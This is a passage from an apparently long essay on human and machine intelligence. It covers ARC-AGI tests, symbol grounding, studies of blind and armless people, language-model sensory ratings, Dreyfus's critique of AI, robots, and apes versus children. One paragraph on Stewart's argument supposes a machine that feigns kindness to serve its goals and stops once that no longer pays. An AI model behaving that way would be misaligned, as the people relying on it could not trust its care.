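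Their explanation of the human advantage holds up better: commercial games are made for people, who already have years of experience with doors, ladders, weapons and other people's motives. A player of the western *Red Dead Redemption* understands what it is to be an outlaw with a bad conscience without a victory message to explain it. One learning program driven by curiosity needed four million key presses, about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually pick up even new kinds of game in under ten hours. That program learned by reinforcement and had no language model, so it's a poor guide to what current systems can do.

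ARC-AGI-3 deliberately excludes this kind of experience by allowing only core knowledge, and it has no real-time play. This makes it a cleaner test of learning but a weaker guide to performance in games that depend on quick reactions or an understanding of ordinary life. There is also some evidence from commercial games. OpenAI cites a recording of GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. However, the game is a sequel, and players have written a great deal about the original. One successful run of one game is also much weaker evidence than winning 100 different games. The standard for general learning proposed by Togelius and his colleagues is still unmet.

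### Abstraction and invention

In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London objects that the ARC tests reward a system for behaving like a human, which is not the same as being intelligent. His team's test instead draws on the mathematical theory of randomness, where the central idea is compression. For example, a short rule, to square each whole number in turn, can replace the list 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and also predict the next number. A truly random sequence has no such rule. Zenil sees science as the same kind of compression, since a few laws of motion replace long tables of planetary positions.

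Zenil's team tested language models on finding such rules, working backwards from data to whatever produced it, and predicting and generating short sequences. Some newer models did worse than their predecessors, which Zenil took as a sign that companies tune their models to tests built around human abilities. The interview appeared in June 2026, so the result cannot cover GPT-6 Astra, whose compact rules for unfamiliar games look very much like the compression he is asking for. His standard for superintelligence is flawless abstraction and prediction, which he says no human can meet, so a model could fail his test badly and still outthink people. Still, he thinks that language models compress a model of the world and can do some basic abstract reasoning, and that those who expected pattern matching and more data to lead to intelligence were more right than he had believed.

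ARC Prize's current objection takes the recent results into account. It says that an "invention gap" remains, the difference between applying known ideas to a new problem and creating new ideas. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to release in early 2027, will test for this gap. ARC Prize thinks the abilities that won the games also contributed to the year's AI proofs in mathematics, so the gap must involve more than solving a problem that somebody has already stated precisely.

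That will be difficult to measure the way the earlier tests measured learning. ARC Prize has always checked that ordinary people can solve its tasks within a short session. If two out of ten members of the public find an idea in half an hour, such as using a teapot to draw a circle, it may be new to them, but it is hardly an invention on the scale of calculus or the theory of evolution. Ideas of that kind come from very few people, often after years of work, so no test centre can produce a human baseline for them.

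## People born blind or without arms, and language models without senses

The ARC-AGI games contain only coloured cells, so players don't need to know how anything tastes, smells or feels. Most human concepts are about a world that people touch, smell and move around in. On one long-standing view, this bodily experience gives words their meaning, and a machine without it only rearranges words. If that is right, people who lack part of the usual experience should also lack part of the concepts. Psychologists have tested this prediction with people born blind and people born without arms. Language models are a more extreme case because they have no senses.

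### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean something to the computer, and not only to the people who read its output. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts how he compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. A learner who looks up the character for "horse" finds only more characters, and looking those up never connects any of them to an actual horse.

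Harnad thought that words ultimately get their meaning from the senses. In his account, as described in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), perception first produces images of things and then reduces them to the features that distinguish one category from another. These categories give meaning to a small set of basic words, which people can combine to build the rest of the language. In Harnad's example, someone who already knows horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

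*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed his argument at AI built from symbols and rules, not neural networks. But in his 2025 essay *Language writ large*, Harnad also applies it to ChatGPT. He holds that language models completely lack the sensing and acting that connect words to things, and suggests that regularities in human language may explain some of the models' apparent depth.

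The symbol grounding problem is about whether a system's words have a meaning of their own. A system could fail in that respect and still answer correctly, so a lack of grounding limits what AI can achieve only if it makes the answers worse. People who say that intelligence needs a body may be making any of three claims:

- *Development*: a mind cannot develop without a body that senses and acts.
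- *Concepts*: certain concepts, such as "red" or "grasp", require the matching experience.
- *Reasoning*: a person or machine without that experience will reason worse about such things.

### Two kittens on a carousel

The best-known evidence for the claim about development comes from an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised kittens mostly in darkness and, for three hours a day, put them in pairs into a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness connected by a bar to a small basket, which carried the other kitten along a matching path. Both saw much the same moving stripes, but only the walking kitten caused the movement.

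After an average of about 30 hours of this, the walking kittens put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and they avoided the deep-looking side of a glass-covered drop. The carried kittens did neither reliably, but caught up after two days of running around freely in the light.

Seeing the stripes was therefore not enough for the carried kittens. They may have needed to learn how the view changed with their own steps, or they may have paid less attention because they had nothing to do. But the tests measured movements guided by sight, not concepts or reasoning, and all the kittens had bodies. A neural network that learns from recorded video is in much the same position as the carried kittens, yet the one that Aw and colleagues trained on video from children's head cameras learned to judge which of two points was further away. Some learners may therefore not need to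 move to learn about depth, even if kittens do. No experiment on people can fully test the claim about development, because nobody can raise a child without a body or senses.

### What people born blind know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He suggested that someone blind might learn that marigolds are yellow but take "yellow" to be a texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with sighted adults. Among other tasks, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour.

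When blind and sighted participants sorted animals into piles, their piles agreed closely for shape (a correlation of 0.81) and texture (0.77), but much less for colour (0.35). Sighted participants put polar bears, sheep and swans together because they are white, while blind participants formed no such groups. Yet colour was the easiest to describe. Sighted participants needed only a word or two for their colour piles, but their descriptions of the shape piles were long and vague. If blind people know about appearance because they remember what sighted people tell them, they should know most about colour.

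Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that robins are birds, and that birds have wings and feathers, can infer that robins have them too. Colour is harder to infer this way, since swans and polar bears have little in common except being white.

The blind participants' mistakes support this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. But inference worked better than eyesight for sharks, which have scales too fine to see easily. Of the blind participants, 55% said sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, compared with 20% of sighted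 people.

People born blind can also reason about colour itself. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested how people expect colour to vary within a category. Blind and sighted participants both thought that two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars, which makes sense because colour helps a stop sign do its job. According to Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, blind participants could reason this way about new objects, and had almost certainly learned to through language. In one such study, however, all the sighted participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, but only half of the blind participants did.

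In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues then asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours 60 objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. Blind people's guesses had a correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted comparison group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people's guesses. Blind and sighted people both gave more colours to objects whose colours serve a purpose, by about the same margin. One blind participant explained that the colours of a fairy-tale book "grab a kid's attention."

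These results are strong evidence against the claim about reasoning, at least for colour. People who have never seen a colour can work out what colours are for and where to expect many of them. The results only partly undermine the claim about concepts, because blind people's knowledge of particular animals and their colours is patchier. Blind people also don't know what it is like to see red, and no sorting task can measure that knowledge.

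### Recognising a gesture without being able to make it

After the discovery of mirror neurons in macaque monkeys, Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues made a stronger claim, that people understand an action by covertly imitating it. In their view, seeing a hand move triggers the commands that would produce the same movement in the observer, who then knows what the other person is doing. They wrote in 2001 that an action is understood when the observer's motor system starts to "resonate" (quoted in Tarhan, Watson and Buxbaum, 2015).

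People born without arms have never moved a hand, so on this theory they should find hand actions hard to understand. In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) ran eight experiments with people whose arms were missing or severely shortened from birth. Despite some variation between individuals, these people recognised, predicted and remembered arm actions as efficiently as everyone else.

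Vannuscorps and Caramazza later qualified this in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), which added three people to the original five. In one experiment, participants watched clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. The clips got longer in steps until the viewer could name the action. The people without normal arms needed a median of 4.3 steps, and the 27 people in the comparison group needed 4.7.

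In another experiment, the participants saw only 12 moving dots marking the actor's main joints. Seven of the people without normal arms recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions and 18 out of 20 other actions. The comparison group recognised 14 and 17. The eighth person, who also had no legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in ordinary video, both groups recognised nearly all of them.

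Vannuscorps and Caramazza compare the motor system's role in recognising actions to lip-reading, which people don't need in a quiet room but which helps in a noisy one. They think that in good conditions people recognise an action by comparing the postures and movements they see with stored descriptions of familiar actions, which is pattern matching. When the view is poor, silently imitating a movement may help people remember it long enough to work out what it was.

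Eight people is a small group, and one of them had normal hands close to the shoulders. People born without arms may also have developed unusually good vision for actions. But patients who lose control of their movements later in life provide similar evidence. Over three years, a brain disease made it increasingly hard for one patient, J.R., to perform actions, but his ability to recognise them remained normal. On the other side, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, asked people to judge whether pictures showed left or right hands. People born with one hand performed differently from both two-handed people and amputees, and made more errors in part of the task. Experience of moving a limb thus helps with some judgments about that limb, but people can recognise actions without having performed them.

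### Language models rate thousands of words

A language model that has learned only from text lacks every human sense. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, Nature Human Behaviour) compared how people and four models from OpenAI and Google rated about 4,400 English words on 18 scales. Seven scales measured qualities not tied to a particular sense, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six measured how much people experience it through senses such as smell or touch, and five how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the hand or torso. The models kept answering the sensory and motor questions by saying that they had no body, so the researchers asked them how human beings experience each word.

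People also disagree with one another about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Training data | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
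| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The ratings of models trained on images matched people's ratings more closely, especially on scales that people associate with sight. A scale's connection with sight explained 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM. Images were probably not the only reason for the improvement, because the companies had also changed other things. GPT-4 almost completely closed the large gap between GPT-3.5's taste ratings and people's, although people's ratings for taste are unrelated to their ratings for sight.

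These models are from 2023. Xu and colleagues obtained similar results with the newer DeepSeek-V3, but companies have released far stronger models since. A model may also score low because its training text lacks the information, rather than because it needs a body. People seldom write about which part of the body they use for something. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance. The ratings measure how accurately a model describes human experience, which is evidence about the claim about concepts, but a model could misjudge how much people associate flowers with their hands and still reason well about growing them.

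Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same questions about colourful objects that they asked their human participants. Its guesses correlated with those of both blind and sighted people at about 0.5, and it also gave more colours to objects whose colours serve a purpose. But it was far off on a few items, such as tape for scrapbooking. Its explanation for instruction manuals began "Most I've seen", so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its answers. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it inferred the number of colours from an object's purpose, as blind people seem to, or relied on a huge memory for text. They also describe GPT-4 as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues list it among the models trained on images. If Xu and colleagues are right, the experiment is weaker evidence of what a model can learn from words alone.

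*The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties that come to mind when they think of a concept. Even for abstract concepts, people mention sensations, feelings and social situations. The study found a large and consistent difference between people and 21 language models, including leading ones. But the researchers also found features related to sensation, inner states and social life inside Google's Gemma models, so these models may have some of this information without mentioning it when they list properties freely.

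Qiu (2025) reports that concepts with a human-like structure can emerge from predicting text alone, and that they match people's judgments and brain activity. This is compatible with the differences Xu and colleagues found, because a model can place "pasta" close to "noodles" and far from "roses", as people do, while giving a poor account of what eating pasta involves.

### Other senses and other people

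One objection to the studies of blind people is that blind people still have bodies. They can hear, touch and walk around, and may use these abilities to make sense of what others tell them about sight. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a 2025 study, offers some evidence for this. Blind and sighted people were asked to express words through silent gestures. Blind people produced gestures relatively less often for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but not for things people can pick up. The two groups shared most of their knowledge, and the differences in detail matched what each group could sense.

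The reply works better for shape than for colour. A blind person can feel that a ball is round, but nothing people hear or touch corresponds to yellow, so what blind people know about colour must come mainly from language. These studies show only that people can reason about what a sense reveals without having that sense. They cannot show that a mind could develop without any senses, because blind people may still need some senses to learn a language.

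Language models have no senses to fall back on unless developers add cameras or microphones, but they can draw on testimony from people who do. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model exploits human grounding "without possessing it". On this account, a model gives good answers about the world where people have written about it accurately and often enough. Blind people depend similarly on testimony to learn about colour, and few would deny that they can really reason about it.

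If X is embodiment, step 2 of the general argument is true of models trained only on text, but step 3 is false wherever other people have already recorded what a reasoner needs to know. Someone with a body had to see colours before anyone could write about them, but others can reason about colours without having seen them. The blind participants who inferred that sharks have scales did better on that question than most sighted people.

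Testimony is less useful for experiences that people rarely put into words. A cook may read that dough should be kneaded until it feels elastic, but few recipes describe how hard to press. People also can't describe a new material that nobody has handled or measured. It has to be examined first, though a machine with suitable instruments could do that without a human body. Written descriptions are probably least useful for skilled movement, because a carpenter or a surgeon has to keep adjusting to what their hands feel.

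## Dreyfus's argument from the body, tested by programs and robots

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who opposed Simon on expertise, thought that bodily skill like the carpenter's underlies all intelligent behaviour, even reading a sentence. He concluded that computers without bodies would fall far short of people, and he made this claim early enough and in enough detail for later programs and robots to test it. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. He thought an easy early success had kept both groups from seeing that their methods could not reach their goals.

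### Why facts and rules run out

AI programs of the time worked with facts and rules that programmers had written down. Marvin Minsky at MIT and others expected that enough of these would give a computer common sense. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) illustrated his doubts with an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation. A boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it in the pen. Readers take this to be a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit into a writing pen. Minsky proposed building knowledge about the sizes of things into the program. Dreyfus answered that this would not be enough, because a spy in a James Bond film who whispers that the box is in the pen may well mean a fountain pen. The usual sizes of pens and boxes are the same in both cases, so the listener also has to understand the situation to know which pen is meant.

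Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress:

1. A program has to know the situation before it can tell which facts matter and what they mean.
2. It can recognise the situation only from other facts, and these are ambiguous too. A knife means one thing at dinner, another in an operating theatre and another in a fight.
3. To interpret those facts it needs a wider situation, which it again has to recognise from facts.
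4. The series ends only with human life as a whole, which people never have to recognise because they are already living it.
5. Nobody can write human life down as a list of facts, because almost any fact may matter at some point.

His example of the last step was a bet on a horse race. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But occasionally the outcome depends on the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or on a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that checked a fixed list of factors would sometimes miss what mattered.

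Dreyfus, drawing on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, thought that people manage because they have bodies. Someone learning to drive follows rules slowly and consciously until the body takes over. Dreyfus thought that the rules then disappear rather than becoming unconscious. He held that perception is a skill of the same kind. Someone who expects water and gets a mouthful of milk tastes neither for a moment, because expecting a particular drink normally shapes how its details taste. A person can also recognise a rough surface by hand, by foot or by eye without comparing lists of features. What counts as relevant depends on what a creature with a body needs. Dreyfus concluded that a machine able to use ordinary language and recognise complex patterns would need a body too.

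Dreyfus left open two ways AI might still succeed. He saw no reason in principle why engineers could not build an artificial body from sufficiently human-like parts. He also left undecided whether a computer could start like a child, with a few fixed responses, and learn the rest, though he knew of nobody working on this.

Dreyfus argued that nobody can capture human know-how in explicit facts and instructions, and that only something with a human-like body can have it. He treated these claims as one case because he saw only two ways to get the background knowledge, from what someone has written down or from lived experience. If a machine can learn it from examples, he could be right that know-how can't be written down but wrong that it requires a body.

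### Dreyfus at the chessboard

In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus reported that the program Simon had worked on lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960, and that no program could yet play even amateur chess. He thought this was because programs could only "count out" possible moves, while a human player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, guided by a vague awareness of the whole position, and then counts out moves. Programmers could shorten the counting with rules of thumb, but these would sometimes discard the winning move, so he expected that people would always be able to win some games that machines could not.

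In 1967 Dreyfus played chess against MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and lost. Greenblatt had given it fifty rules of thumb based on his own knowledge of chess, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study technology, recounts that Dreyfus had said a computer could not beat even a child, and that Greenblatt later remarked that Dreyfus wasn't a particularly good player. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) mentions that Dreyfus also called himself a rank amateur. But he insisted that what he wrote in 1965 was a correct description of that year's programs, not a prediction.

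On that point he was right, and one loss by a weak player proves little. His remarks in 1972 are more damaging. He noted that MacHack had stopped improving and added that this was just what one should expect, given the limitations of digital computers. Twenty-five years later Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Simon's prediction was thirty years too early, but Dreyfus had greatly underestimated how well chess programs could play.

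Dreyfus's diagnosis of chess programs was more accurate than his forecast. He wrote that they lacked anything like the master's way of seeing some areas of the board as promising and others as threatening. AlphaZero's network does something similar when it picks out moves for the search to explore, and it learned to do so without a body. Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion without any such network, so beating him did not require what Dreyfus said was missing.

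In a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus of the general error of believing that no program could do something because he could not imagine how one might. The accusation was fair in the case of chess.

### Right about rules

Dreyfus made predictions about much more than chess. In the 1972 book, he sorted intelligent activities by the kind of program that could handle them, and for some he wrote "None". The table compares several of his verdicts with what has happened since.

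| Activity | Dreyfus in 1972 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Programs can search but will soon run into trouble | Programs beat the best people |
| Solving riddles | No kind of program | Reasoning models solve riddles such as the one about the coffee bean |
| Translating ordinary language | No kind of program | Language models do it every day |
| Typing out anyone's speech | Further progress unlikely | Ordinary software does it |
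| Recognising varied and distorted patterns | No kind of program | Neural networks do it, with some weak spots |

Dreyfus was judging rule-based programs, and he was largely right about them outside games and formal problems, though all five verdicts look bad now. Five American government agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation in ten years, but according to an official report in 1966, there was no prospect of a useful result. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had hoped that their General Problem Solver would show how people think, but in 1967 Newell announced that he was ending work on the program. The later successes with translation, speech and images came mainly from networks that learned from examples, without being given a rule for the word "pen".

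The rules Dreyfus attacked were rules about things in the world, such as pens, boxes and birthday parties. Neural networks run on digital computers, which only do arithmetic, but that arithmetic contains no such rules. Dreyfus had accepted in 1965 that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain, but he thought that in practice nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long. The success of neural networks therefore supports his claim about rules, while his claim about bodies has to be judged separately.

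### Neural networks and the rabbit's nose

Dreyfus saw this development coming earlier than many people in AI. In the late 1980s, he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described the field as divided between a school that manipulated symbols, relied on logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, and one that simulated neurons, relied on statistics and took learning as its model. In 1992 his old book came out again as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, with a new introduction in which he welcomed neural networks as evidence that a system can act skilfully without stored rules.

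Dreyfus doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do. His example was an army network that had supposedly learned to spot tanks in photographs of a forest. The pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had only learned to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones. The story may well be a legend, but networks can learn the wrong pattern in this way. Dreyfus thought that a network would generalise correctly from its examples only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a human-like body. Yet a network with none of these formed a usable map of Manhattan when it was trained on more varied routes.

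Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, returned to the problem of relevance. Minsky had suggested describing typical situations, such as a birthday party, and the facts that normally matter in them. Dreyfus replied that the program would need another description to recognise that it was at a birthday party, another to recognise when that description applied, and so on. He looked for a better idea in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had recorded rabbits' brain activity as they sniffed. The patterns reflected what a smell meant to the rabbit, such as food, and not just the odour. When the rabbit learned a new smell, the patterns for all the others changed too. Freeman contrasted this with computer memory, where adding an item leaves the old ones unchanged.

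Artificial neural networks are closer to the rabbit than to the filing system in this respect, because new training changes weights that earlier learning also depends on. Dreyfus still thought that, besides a model of the brain, the program would need a detailed model of a body very much like ours, with its desires, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He thought such a project had no chance in the real world.

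Dreyfus died in 2017, three years before GPT-3. Language models have since learned to translate, explain and converse without a body, and no engineer gave them the model of a body that he had asked for. These tasks require them to pick out what matters from an endless number of things that might. They succeed far too often for his 2007 conclusion to be true, though they still make the sort of mistake he had in mind. One model, for example, played an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game as if it were Breakout.

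A defender could answer that language models do contain a model of human bodies and needs, because they were trained on so much text about them. That may be right, but then a machine can acquire the background without having a body, from what people with bodies have written, much as people born blind learn about colour. Dreyfus argued that this background could not be put into words. Apparently enough of it shows in how people use words, even though nobody ever listed it.

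### Easy for people, hard for machines

Simon once predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. But he added, in a passage that Dreyfus quotes, that automating a flexible brain would be feasible long before automating flexible senses, hands and legs. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the same contrast famous in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and it is now called Moravec's paradox. He observed that computers could already do well on intelligence tests and at draughts but could not match the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that evolution has been improving how animals see and move for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is so recent that people are still bad at it and find it difficult only for that reason.

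Moravec and Dreyfus drew different conclusions from the same failures. If Moravec was right, a machine could reason superbly and still move badly. Dreyfus asked whether the "higher" abilities might develop from the "lower" ones and depend on them for guidance. If so, a machine that cannot handle a cluttered room should also have trouble with abstract thought.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, turned this second possibility into an engineering programme. Most robots of the 1980s built an internal description of their surroundings, planned a route through it and then moved. The description was often out of date by the time they did. Brooks's robots checked their sensors repeatedly and reacted directly to the readings. He called the world its own best model. A robot group at the Stanford Research Institute had reached the same idea by 1972, after spending 90% of its simulation effort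 on the surroundings. Brooks argued that higher intellect requires the ability to see and move in a changing environment, so engineers should begin with insect-level intelligence and work upwards.

Brooks's insect-like robots worked. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus praised them as an important advance but noted that, like ants, they responded only to fixed features of their environment and hardly learned. Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett then jumped from insects to a humanoid called Cog, which was supposed to speak, handle objects under the guidance of its eyes and explore its own abilities. By 2007 Cog was in a museum and, according to Dreyfus, had reached none of its goals. Dennett told him that progress had been real but slow, because there were too few graduate students. Brooks was less sure, and had wondered whether AI was missing something fundamental about living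 things. Cog's failure means that building from the bottom up never delivered the higher abilities it was supposed to lead to, but it doesn't refute the approach, since the project was short and computers were slow.

Robot builders have since taken the opposite approach. Pezzulo and colleagues describe how many of today's systems start from a language model and add images and actions afterwards, whereas children learn words for a world they can already handle. Developers start with language because no other kind of data exists in comparable amounts. Pezzulo and colleagues consider starting with language a weakness. To pass someone a fragile cup carefully, a robot has to locate it, work out how to grip it and predict what will happen if it falls, and they doubt that language alone can teach all this.

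### Robots in late 2026

In 1972 Dreyfus reported that a robot arm at MIT could pick up blocks. According to rumour, a more flexible arm had been there since 1965, but nobody had managed to program it to move. Dreyfus explained the difficulty using the example of scratching an itch. The ear and the upper back are close together, but people scratch them with entirely different movements, and a program that calculates positions in space has to handle such abrupt changes in movement.

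Robots have improved a lot since then. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is only one kind of job, and one failure in 25 is a lot on a production line, but the robot was doing real factory work.

General-purpose language models can also control robots. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Within a few weeks of that test, the same model scored 100% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The two tests have no common scale, and controlling a body from outside is harder than having one. Still, the results are consistent with Moravec's observation that perception and movement are harder for computers than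 reasoning and games.

The 61 successes are also a problem for Brooks and Dreyfus. If higher abilities had to grow out of bodily ones, a system trained largely on text should be unable to control a body, and a system that controls a body this unreliably should reason badly, but neither is true.

Models are also weak at visual perception, even when the task requires no movement. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy but at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when each had to answer correctly every time, across repeated attempts and slightly changed versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

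Dreyfus would have expected trouble here, because he thought that people learn to see by focusing, changing position and reaching for things. Models that learn from finished pictures do none of this. But the exam can't separate his explanation from simpler ones, such as models taking in images with too little detail. Since the questions came from models' past mistakes, the exam shows where errors remain but gives little evidence of how often they occur in ordinary use.

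So machines do not yet outthink people at everything. Packing parts and reading pictures should count as thinking, because much of the brain's work is controlling movement and interpreting what the eyes see, and excluding such tasks would make it far too easy to declare machines ahead. But machines have become very good at abstract reasoning while remaining clumsy, so whatever holds robots back does not limit reasoning to the same degree. A shortage of data would explain the difference well, since people have written down an enormous amount of reasoning but hardly anyone has recorded how hard their fingers press. If that is the main cause, robots should keep improving as they collect data from their own practice.

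### A nervous system that can be hurt

In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) defends the importance of the body but grants that AI may come to surpass people on almost every measure, including reasoning, science and art, and that robots may become faster and stronger. He argues that machines will never have a central nervous system. Emotions such as fear, grief and love are bodily states. Fear, for example, makes the heart race and sends blood to the muscles. In his view, people understand what their actions do to others because they can suffer, and only this understanding can support a lasting ethics. He concludes that people should remain in charge however clever machines become.

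He anticipates the reply that a machine might learn to behave exactly like a kind person. He answers that such a machine would resemble a psychopath, who imitates empathy convincingly and is dangerous for that reason. It might treat people lovingly because it had calculated that this served its goals, and stop as soon as it calculated that this no longer did.

That is a serious worry about whether people could trust such a machine, but it is weaker as an argument about thinking. Feeling pain may be the only way to know what pain is like, but a doctor who has never had a kidney stone can judge how urgently a patient needs relief. A nervous system also doesn't guarantee good judgement. Rabbits have one but develop no ethics, and Stewart describes the world people have made as torn by injustice. He also asserts that a nervous system has to grow and that nobody could build or simulate one, but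 biologists have not established this.

Stewart's strongest argument is about motives. Dreyfus had said that things matter to people because people have needs, and a language model can identify what matters to people without anything mattering to it. Such a machine might give excellent advice on how to prevent famine, but a higher score on a reasoning test would not show whether it would still care about the answer when nobody was asking.

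## Apes, toddlers and lost explorers: learning from others

Dreyfus and Stewart thought each person's body explains what is special about people, but many anthropologists and psychologists credit what people learn from one another. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, quoted by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, attributes our success in so many environments to our "unique ability to learn from others, not to our raw brainpower". If he is right, a machine could be cleverer than any individual and still lack what made humanity successful.

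### Children against apes

Human brains are about three times as large as those of great apes. If a bigger brain improved every kind of intelligence equally, children should beat apes by similar margins on every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each took the same 16 tests, over three to five hours in total. The physical tests covered space, quantities, causes and tools. The social tests covered copying a solution, communicating, and working out what another person was looking at or trying to do.

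| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Following gaze and inferring intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

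Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people evolved special skills for learning what their group knows, and that children use these skills to build most other human abilities. They also mentioned a rival explanation, that the human speciality may be reasoning about hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. This fits the finding that children did better than apes on physical tests with hidden causes, such as the noise test.

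About two thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees comes from the copying test, which had only three trials. Children beat chimpanzees by an average of 38 percentage points across all three social scales, but by only 20 points on the two that exclude copying. Herrmann and colleagues later described the copying result as a preference, since apes often like to solve a problem in their own way. An ape that ignores a demonstration may therefore still be able to learn from it.

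In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) objected to the whole comparison because the children sat with a parent, heard instructions and dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes were alone behind a barrier and dealt with a member of another species. These differences would matter most in the social tests. Herrmann and colleagues replied that the children had been shyer than the apes, and that shyness did not predict social scores in any of the species. They also cited a survey by Boesch himself, which had concluded that the use of human experimenters did not seem to explain why people did better.

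Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, extended the criticism to nine studies, including this one. In all nine, the children and the apes differed in their surroundings, their previous experience, and how researchers recruited and tested them. In nearly all, they also differed in age. Herrmann's apes were 3 to 21 years old. In an earlier study that tested whether apes could follow a pointing finger, the two apes raised among people did as well as the children. Tomasello and Call (2008) defended such comparisons partly by saying that captive apes, especially those raised by people, seem to have more cognitive skills than wild ones. But that also suggests upbringing matters a great deal.

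Later studies answer some of these objections. Wobber (2014), in *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, compared 48 children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, the children were ahead only on social tasks. By four, they were also ahead on physical tasks, on which the apes had hardly improved. This fits the idea that children learn about the physical world through other people, though a general ability that develops later would produce the same pattern. Many of the apes were orphans, but losing a mother doesn't explain low social scores. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* found that orphans matched apes raised by their mothers on social tasks and did worse only on physical ones.

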